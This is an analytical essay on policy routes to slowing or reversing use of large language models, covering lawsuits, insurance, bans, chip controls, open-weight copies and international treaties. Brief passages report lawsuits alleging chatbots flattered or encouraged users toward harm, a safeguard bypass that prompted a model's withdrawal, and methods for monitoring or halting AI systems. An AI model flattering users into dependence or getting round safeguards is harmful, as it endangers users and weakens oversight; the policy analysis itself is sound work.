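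Some other cases concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. A murder and suicide led to one claim in state court and another in federal court, where a judge refused in April to wait for the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI responds that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

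OpenAI could probably afford to lose most of the families' suits. Losing 50 at $10 million each would cost $500 million, about 5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. State governments are a bigger financial threat, because consumer protection laws often allow a penalty for each violation. In a state with a million ChatGPT users, a hypothetical penalty of $5,000 per user would total $5 billion.

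Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight accuse the company of making false claims about safety, collecting children's data without proper consent, and using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent on its models. If the states force OpenAI to remove the flattery and imitation of emotion, people may spend less time on ChatGPT. This is probably the most direct way the current suits could reduce use, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

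Judges can also restrict an individual user's access. In April 2026 a woman accused her former boyfriend of using ChatGPT to harass her, and a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. It sent questions to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, under a power to study an industry rather than punish it. A year later it was also investigating possible violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither inquiry appears to have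 limited anyone's access to a chatbot so far.

None of this has visibly slowed the growth of ChatGPT. It might have grown faster without the suits, but there is no similar chatbot free of lawsuits to compare it with.

### Copyright

Copyright holders have won larger publicly known sums than injured users. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, Anthropic could have owed more than $70 billion, which would probably have bankrupted it at the time.

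Judges disagree about whether training on copyrighted work is itself lawful. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but he thought plaintiffs would win many similar cases. In February 2025 another federal judge, Stephanos Bibas, had rejected a fair use defence from a legal research company, though its AI did not generate text. In November 2025 London's High Court mostly rejected Getty Images' claim against the image-generation company Stability AI, and a week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. The US Department of Justice has since supported OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted writing is lawful, as Bot Mutiny notes.

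A one-off payment for training data adds to the cost of training, so it has little effect on the use of a finished model. A licence fee on every answer would make a model more expensive to use, and an order to destroy a model would end its hosted use. Courts have so far preferred monetary remedies to destruction, although *The New York Times* asked for models containing its work to be destroyed when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

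### Insurers' exclusions

Companies buy insurance to replace the risk of a rare, ruinous claim with a predictable premium, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, because their business usually depends on claims being mostly independent.

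Insurance exclusions for AI are likely to affect small organizations that use language models most. Suppose an accounting firm with ten employees has a 1 in 400 chance each year of facing a $200,000 claim over something its chatbot told a client. The expected cost is only $500 a year, and a large bank would pay such a claim itself. But a single uninsured claim could close the accounting firm, so a cautious owner might give up a chatbot that saves several thousand dollars a year.

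When some insurers exclude AI losses, others may cover them. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots. Governments can also subsidize coverage, as the United States did when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurance paid. No study appears to have measured whether AI exclusions have made companies use LLMs less.

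### Light aircraft and medical implants

Older products provide better evidence on whether liability shrinks a market. American manufacturers delivered 17,811 light and business aircraft in 1978 but 928 in 1994, a fall of 95%. By the industry's account, its yearly liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1985, or about $100,000 for each aircraft delivered that year. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986. In August 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and the industry delivered about 2,800 aircraft in 2000.

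That was three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the 1978 one, so liability was probably only one cause of the collapse. Deliveries began to fall in 1979, before liability costs peaked, as fuel prices and interest rates rose. A tax credit for buying equipment ended in 1986. New aircraft also had to compete with the thousands sold in the 1970s, most of which could still fly. The recovery after 1994 coincided with a long economic boom.

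Americans also kept flying the aircraft they had. The Federal Aviation Administration counted about 211,000 active general aviation aircraft in 1980 and 173,000 in 1994, a fall of 18%. Liability for LLMs could similarly discourage companies from releasing new models while people continue to use the old ones.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied what happened when an aircraft turned 18 and its manufacturer could no longer be sued. The probability of an accident fell by about 14%, largely because owners who could no longer count on suing the manufacturer became more careful. They flew slightly less and took fewer risks, for example by flying less at night. By this logic, making users responsible for an LLM's errors might reduce risky use more than suing its developer would.

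*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines medical implants. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the manufacturer, Vitek, which went bankrupt. They then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from the sales. Suits over silicone breast implants followed, and several large chemical companies stopped supplying materials for permanent implants.

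Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these suits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patents for the raw materials did not change significantly. The suppliers lost little by leaving, because implants were a tiny part of their business. OpenAI could similarly forbid mental health start-ups to build on its models and lose little revenue. The start-ups could then use open-weight models, but they would have no large company to share the damages.

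Patent counts don't show how many patients received implants. Liability can also encourage invention. Galasso and Luo's earlier *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that after American states limited doctors' liability, they produced fewer medical device patents, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. The threat of lawsuits over LLMs might likewise create a market for software that checks their answers, which would make LLMs easier to use at work.

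### Therapy, courts and prohibited practices

Some rules forbid a particular use. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies and professionals from using AI to provide therapy or make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for notes and scheduling. Ash, an AI therapy app, began turning away people in Illinois, but they can still describe their problems to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as therapy.

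Such rules can drive out specialised products while general-purpose chatbots stay available. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that had served about 1.5 million people, closed in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost of meeting federal requirements for medical devices. Nobody seems to have checked whether people in Illinois now discuss their mental health with chatbots less than people in neighbouring states do.

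Medical licensing laws might apply to general chatbots. Bot Mutiny reports that Pennsylvania's medical board acted against Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its characters had posed as a licensed doctor. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. If courts accept that argument, OpenAI would have a strong reason to make ChatGPT refuse many medical questions.

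Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023, but such filings have become more common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps a public database of them, said he was finding about two cases a week before the spring of 2025 and two or three a day by that autumn. When Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from an Alabama case in July 2025, she said there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment worked. Part of the rise may come from opponents checking citations more carefully. Many offenders are people representing themselves.

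A small fine may not persuade a lawyer to check the citations in a brief written with an LLM. Suppose the LLM saves the lawyer $1,500 of work, checking the citations costs $300 of time, and an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of leading to a fine. If the fine is $5,000, the expected penalty is $250, so skipping the check is cheaper. If the fine is $10,000, the expected penalty is $500, so the lawyer checks. In both cases the lawyer keeps using the LLM, because it saves more than the check or the expected penalty costs.

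In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that the legal profession's rules allow lawyers to use generative AI if they understand its limits and review its output. In the association's surveys, the share of respondents using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, despite widely reported fines for its misuse.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and most systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Most of the eight involve biometric data or scoring people rather than chatbots. The bans cover particular uses, so an employer can still use an LLM for other tasks, such as writing employees' contracts.

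### Why laws on developers don't reduce use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate AI developers but do not restrict ordinary use of AI. Both mainly cover companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

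These duties stay much the same whether a model answers a million questions a day or a billion. If compliance cost OpenAI $20 million a year, that would be about 0.04% of its annualised revenue. The laws could affect use if a developer delayed or withdrew a model because of its safety test results, but customers would probably keep using the previous model.

Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to limiting use. Since January 2026, it has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. It is unknown whether the reminders shorten conversations.

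### Governments as customers

Governments can refuse to buy a model without forbidding anyone else to use it. Australia, Taiwan, Texas and New York State barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 because they feared that China could obtain the data. The US House of Representatives had barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot a year earlier. Such bans mostly lead officials to switch to another chatbot that their employer approves. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

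Governments have done much more to spread LLMs than to restrict them. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, arranged for each federal agency to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 a year. That December the Pentagon launched an LLM platform for its roughly 3 million staff, and it passed a million users in about two months. Estonia began giving secondary school pupils access to chatbots in autumn 2025.

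The US Government Accountability Office found that generative AI projects at selected federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, though this count does not measure how many people used them. The British government measured use more directly when it gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and more than 80% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

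A government refusal to buy LLMs would barely affect total use if it covered only officials. The Pentagon's entire staff of 3 million equals a quarter of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A refusal could matter more in public schools and hospitals, where the state also decides which tools millions of pupils and patients encounter. The low price in the $1 contracts lasted only a year, so its end can test how attached officials are to the models. If agencies cancel when suppliers ask for the full price, that will suggest much of the federal government's use depended on the discount.

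## What each degree of reversal would require

A school can ban LLMs on its own. A lasting fall in worldwide use would require rival governments to cooperate, and eliminating LLMs almost entirely would also require them to search private computers.

| Degree | Measures | Who must agree | How to check | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Taxes on inference, fewer data centres, AI features that stay off until a user turns them on | One large country or a few suppliers | Suppliers' billing records | Some free services and new uses |
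| Decline in one field or place | Supervised work, controlled devices, professional rules | The authority in charge and most of its members | Supervision, inspection, anonymous surveys | Time saved in that field |
| Decline overall | A cap on hosted inference, control of large groups of chips, an end to new open-weight releases | The United States, China and most other countries able to host large models | Inspectors in data centres, records of chip sales | Many everyday and professional uses |
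| Near-disappearance | All of the above, and the deletion of private copies | Nearly every state and most of the public | Searches of private computers | Almost everything, including uses that few people object to |

### Slower growth

If chatbot visits keep growing at the 37% a year that Graphite estimated, a measure that removed a tenth of visits and then had no further effect would delay growth by only about four months. A government that wanted growth to stay slow would have to keep tightening its measures, for example by raising a tax on tokens every year. To hold visits at their current level, it would have to prevent 27% of the visits people would otherwise make after one year, and 47% after two.

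The United States could slow the worldwide growth in the use of large language models largely by itself, because American companies run most of the popular chatbots outside China. People who rely on free services and can't afford a subscription would lose the most.

### Decline in one field or place

An institution can reduce LLM use on its own if it can watch people work. Suppose a university course with 200 students replaces four take-home essays with essays written in four supervised two-hour sessions. With one supervisor for every 40 students, this takes 40 hours of staff time and nearly ends LLM use in writing the essays. Students could still prepare with a chatbot at home, where the university can't watch them, so a rule against this would reduce it only if most students agreed with the rule.

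A profession that gives up LLMs also has to keep its members' competitors from using them. Law and medicine could do this more easily than translation or illustration, because nobody may practise law or medicine without a licence. A licensing body could inspect a sample of members' files, but it would struggle to detect a lawyer who used an LLM on a personal phone and retyped the answer.

### Decline overall: hosted services

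Of the four layers that a government would have to deal with, hosted services are the easiest to close. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that worried officials.

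The order showed that a government can take a leading model offline almost at once. It probably had little effect on total use, because Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed available. To reduce total use, a government would have to regulate every supplier, but it wouldn't have to close them all. It could set a yearly cap on tokens and auction shares of the cap to suppliers, much as some governments sell permits to emit carbon. Suppliers would then drop the uses that earned them least.

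American law provides no procedure for this. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, notes that Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems and that the government never published the legal basis of its June order. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible and the harm was informational, economic or social, the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal authority or of an institution to use it, not a lack of technology.

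The technology for controlling ordinary suppliers mostly exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that large providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. For example, cloud companies could check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. But these ratings depend on the supplier cooperating. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat. Existing rules wouldn't help either, because the thresholds in the EU's AI Act count only the computing power used in training.

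### Decline overall: AI inside other software

A cap on tokens would also affect most of the AI in search engines and office software, because those products send their requests to data centres too. A government could go further and require suppliers to keep these features off until users turned them on. Inspectors could check this by buying an ordinary phone or subscription. More American adults read AI search summaries than use chatbots, so turning the summaries off by default might reduce the number of users more than closing a popular chatbot would.

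Some phones and browsers run small language models on the device. Apple or Google could remove these with an update, because they still control the software. Inspectors would have more trouble with the thousands of companies whose accounting or customer service programs use an LLM that customers never see. If the model is hosted, inspectors could find it in the supplier's billing records, but if a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, perhaps nobody outside the company knows.

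### Decline overall: copies that nobody can recall

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company still planned to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) so that other organisations could host and modify it. In November it published the weights of an improved version. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes instructions for running the model on one's own server. If China closed Moonshot, every downloaded copy would still work, because a model can run without contacting its developer.

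These copies are nearly as capable as the best hosted models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it depends partly on when one measures it.

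Other methods give larger estimates of the gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a wider gap on those with secret questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the secret tests are probably a better guide.

| Estimate | Period | Gap |
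|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average on its own index | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | After January 2025 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | After January 2025 | 8–10 months |

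Kimi's own results vary in the same way. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that in October only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi on Artificial Analysis's main index. But Kimi came 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Even a ten-month gap would leave private users with models much better than the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people used in 2024.

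A model of this size is easy to store but hard to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer at a useful speed, however, the model has to be held in the fast memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the compressed parameters alone would need 18 chips. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but very few households could.

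Smaller models need far less hardware. Mozilla reports that the best model that can run on one server scores ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that can run on one graphics card scores 23 points below. A government that closed the hosted services and controlled large groups of chips could therefore take Kimi away from nearly everyone, but it would have much more trouble stopping people from running a weaker model on a gaming computer.

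### Would old copies lose their value?

Weights don't wear out, but an unmaintained model would become less useful for some tasks. A model from 2026 would still translate French into English in 2036, but it wouldn't know about a tax law passed in 2029 unless the user pasted in the text, and it would write code for outdated versions of software. Somebody would also have to update the programs that run the model to fix security flaws and keep them working on new computers.

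Businesses already find this work difficult. Mozilla describes a survey of 1,411 developers in which 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models. Developers who had stopped using open models complained about cost about as often as those who hadn't. The main difference was that those who had stopped complained more about practical problems such as maintenance. If hosted services closed, many companies would probably give up LLMs rather than run their own, while hobbyists would carry on.

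How fast people abandoned old copies would also depend on the alternatives. Users now drop a model when a better one appears. If a ban removed everything newer, a copy from 2026 might be the best model anyone could get, and it would still save people as much time as it did before. A stored copy could also become easier to use. If chips with more memory became cheap, somebody who saved Kimi to a drive in 2026 might be able to run it at home in the 2030s.

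### Decline overall: chips and new training

Governments would have more success controlling chips than copies of models. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, restricting the release of open-weight models and shutting down chip factories face no technological hurdles. The paper gives its lowest readiness rating to monitoring or restricting consumer computers, and to devices inside chips that would report their location or enforce rules on their use.

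Only a few dozen advanced factories make the chips that matter for AI, so Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on producing new chips. Rival countries could check that a factory had closed by looking at satellite images and electricity use. In 2025 the world's AI computing power was on course to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a moratorium then would have prevented most of that growth.

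It would reduce present use much more slowly. Existing chips would run for several more years, and better software would let each of them serve more people. Total use would start to fall only when chips broke down faster than software improved. A ban on new training would help mainly by preventing new open-weight models from replacing the ageing ones.

### What near-disappearance would add

Ending nearly all use would mean removing the models from private computers. A government could order websites to stop offering model weights, make it a crime to possess them, and require operating systems to find and delete them. But people could encrypt the files or keep them on an offline drive. Enforcement would then have to extend into homes, as it did when the occupation authorities disarmed Japan.

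Unlike an illegal gun, one surviving copy of a model can be duplicated a million times at almost no cost. Nearly every country would also have to take part, because people elsewhere could download a model from any country that allowed it, just as Italians used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

Another kind of AI that does the same work better might also replace LLMs, as electric motors replaced steam engines in factories. This would require no ban, but few opponents of LLMs would be satisfied with it.

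### International agreements

Most proposed AI treaties aim to prevent more powerful systems and would let people keep the ones they have. The most detailed is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. MIRI expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training according to the number of calculations involved.

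| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ calculations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The draft would prohibit training new models on that scale but let people keep using DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues say they want to preserve access to current AI, and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

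The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Without the ban, the limit on training would soon stop working, because the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 243 times as many calculations. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

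The draft leaves present use alone, but it would give governments much of what they would need to reduce it later. They would have a register of AI chips, inspectors in data centres and ways to tell whether a chip was training a model or running one. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s have slightly too little memory to run the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though newer chips have more memory for the same computing power. A coalition that could enforce these rules could probably also enforce a cap on hosted inference.

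Barnett and colleagues summarise two other plans with similar aims. *A Narrow Path* would use licences and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, and *Keep the Future Human* would limit the computing power behind autonomous AI that is smarter than people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty that would forbid states to develop or deploy superintelligence. It also fairly criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for defending its claim about the danger much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best response and that states need one now.

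A plan that Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up" comes closest to forcing use to fall. It assumes that governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They might then switch off AI chips completely, or allow only tasks that inspectors had checked. Even this plan is meant to let society return to AI once that is safe.

Most such agreements are also temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. These terms make sense for a treaty meant to give safety researchers more time. A treaty meant to reduce LLM use would probably have to last much longer, since people could start using LLMs again when it ended.

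### Rivalry between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke assumes an American lead of seven months. Raschka's three-month gap is between a Chinese model and an American one, so the lead may now be shorter, although American companies may have stronger unreleased models.

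An agreement to use LLMs less would be harder to reach than one about training. Both governments might fear superintelligence enough to give it up together, but they don't share a similar fear of translation or routine programming. They would also lose economic and military benefits they already have.

Compliance would also be harder to verify. Large training runs need thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding them, but an army could run a finished model on a few servers in a basement. Finke points out that unless countries can shut down each other's chips, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a government that expected to go undetected would have little reputation at stake.

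### Free speech and privacy

The US Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, but several of its rulings would help a company that challenged a ban. In 2011 it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and in 2017 a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. A tax on tokens might resemble Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which the Court rejected in 1983.

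A law that didn't regulate what people write would have a better chance of being upheld. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because of the data the app collected about Americans. Limits on chips or electricity would be easier to defend in court than a rule against AI-generated essays.

Privacy law would mostly protect individual users. Ansari notes that monitoring every request intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications. A law that required suppliers to store every conversation to enforce a ban would be open to the same legal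 challenge.

Searches for private copies would face even stronger objections. American police generally need a warrant for a particular home, supported by evidence, so they couldn't search every house with a powerful graphics card. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, though it later allowed states to punish possession of sexual images of children. Lawmakers who wanted to ban possession of model weights would have to argue that the weights are more like those images than like other obscene material.

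### Who would lose most

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) severely criticizes chatbots but accepts that they benefit some disabled people, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary software. For example, since 2023 blind people have used the app Be My Eyes to photograph a letter or a food label and hear an AI describe it. Losing this help would matter far more than having to write emails without AI.

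A ban could exempt disabled people, but the exemption would be hard to keep narrow. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people have a significant disability. Most of them don't need an LLM, but hosted services would have to stay open for those who do, and users would have to prove a disability to a technology company. It would be simpler to let everyone use LLMs for certain purposes, such as translation and describing images.

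Workers' losses would depend on how quickly use fell. If the 20,000 British civil servants who tried Copilot really saved 26 minutes a day, replacing that time would take nearly 1,200 more full-time staff. A government could recruit and train them over several years, but not in the month after a sudden ban. Companies that had dismissed their translators or stopped training junior programmers would need even longer.

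### Could political will change this?

People who favour a halt reply that most of these obstacles are political, and that politics can change quickly. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, but expected it to appear if leaders understood the risks. Supporters of a halt are right that the physical task is manageable for chips, because so few factories make them.

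Concern has grown. Perez reports that 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development. In the US elections that November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

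*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the news site Transformer, concludes that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favoured safety did well. Transformer now considers strong AI legislation much more likely. Such legislation would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

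The elections are better evidence of political will for the milder degrees of reversal than for the stronger ones. Voters who want lower electricity bills may support limits on data centres, and parents may support age limits on chatbots, without wanting adults to use LLMs less. Campaigning for those limits is very different from promising to take ChatGPT away from the half of American adults who use chatbots.

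Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the political will came later, a ban could stop new releases, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Delay matters less for chips, because existing ones eventually fail and a moratorium would stop their replacement.

### Narrower systems instead of abolition

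Some critics would rather replace general chatbots than abolish LLMs. Ghosh and colleagues argue for tools that do one job, take defined inputs and produce results that users can check. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather. They want governments to favour such tools when buying for schools, hospitals and offices, and to fund open models that communities can adapt. Where a chatbot remains, it could offer several answers instead of one confident reply.

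This might not reduce LLM use much. AlphaFold and FourCastNet aren't LLMs, but Ghosh and colleagues also cite with some approval Google's NotebookLM, which uses an LLM to answer questions about documents the user uploads. A hospital that replaced a general chatbot with a tool for summarising patients' records could send just as many requests to an LLM, though a nurse couldn't ask the tool to write a love letter or act as a therapist.

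Participants in the study *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) wanted smaller models designed for particular purposes. But a single chatbot that does everything is convenient, even for critics such as Ghosh and colleagues, who disclose that they used Claude and Gemini for brainstorming and ChatGPT to help polish their paper.

Narrower systems could also fail as Woebot did, under rules that don't apply to general chatbots. To prevent this, governments would have to make narrow tools cheaper to approve than general ones, or apply the same medical rules to general chatbots that give medical advice.

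MIRI's draft also allows narrow AI, such as self-driving cars, so critics of chatbots and opponents of superintelligence could support some of the same policies. But narrower models are often smaller, which makes them harder to control. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. That model recognises images, but small language models can run on phones too. The phones' owners wouldn't have to worry about a supplier raising its prices or closing, and no government could switch the models off remotely.
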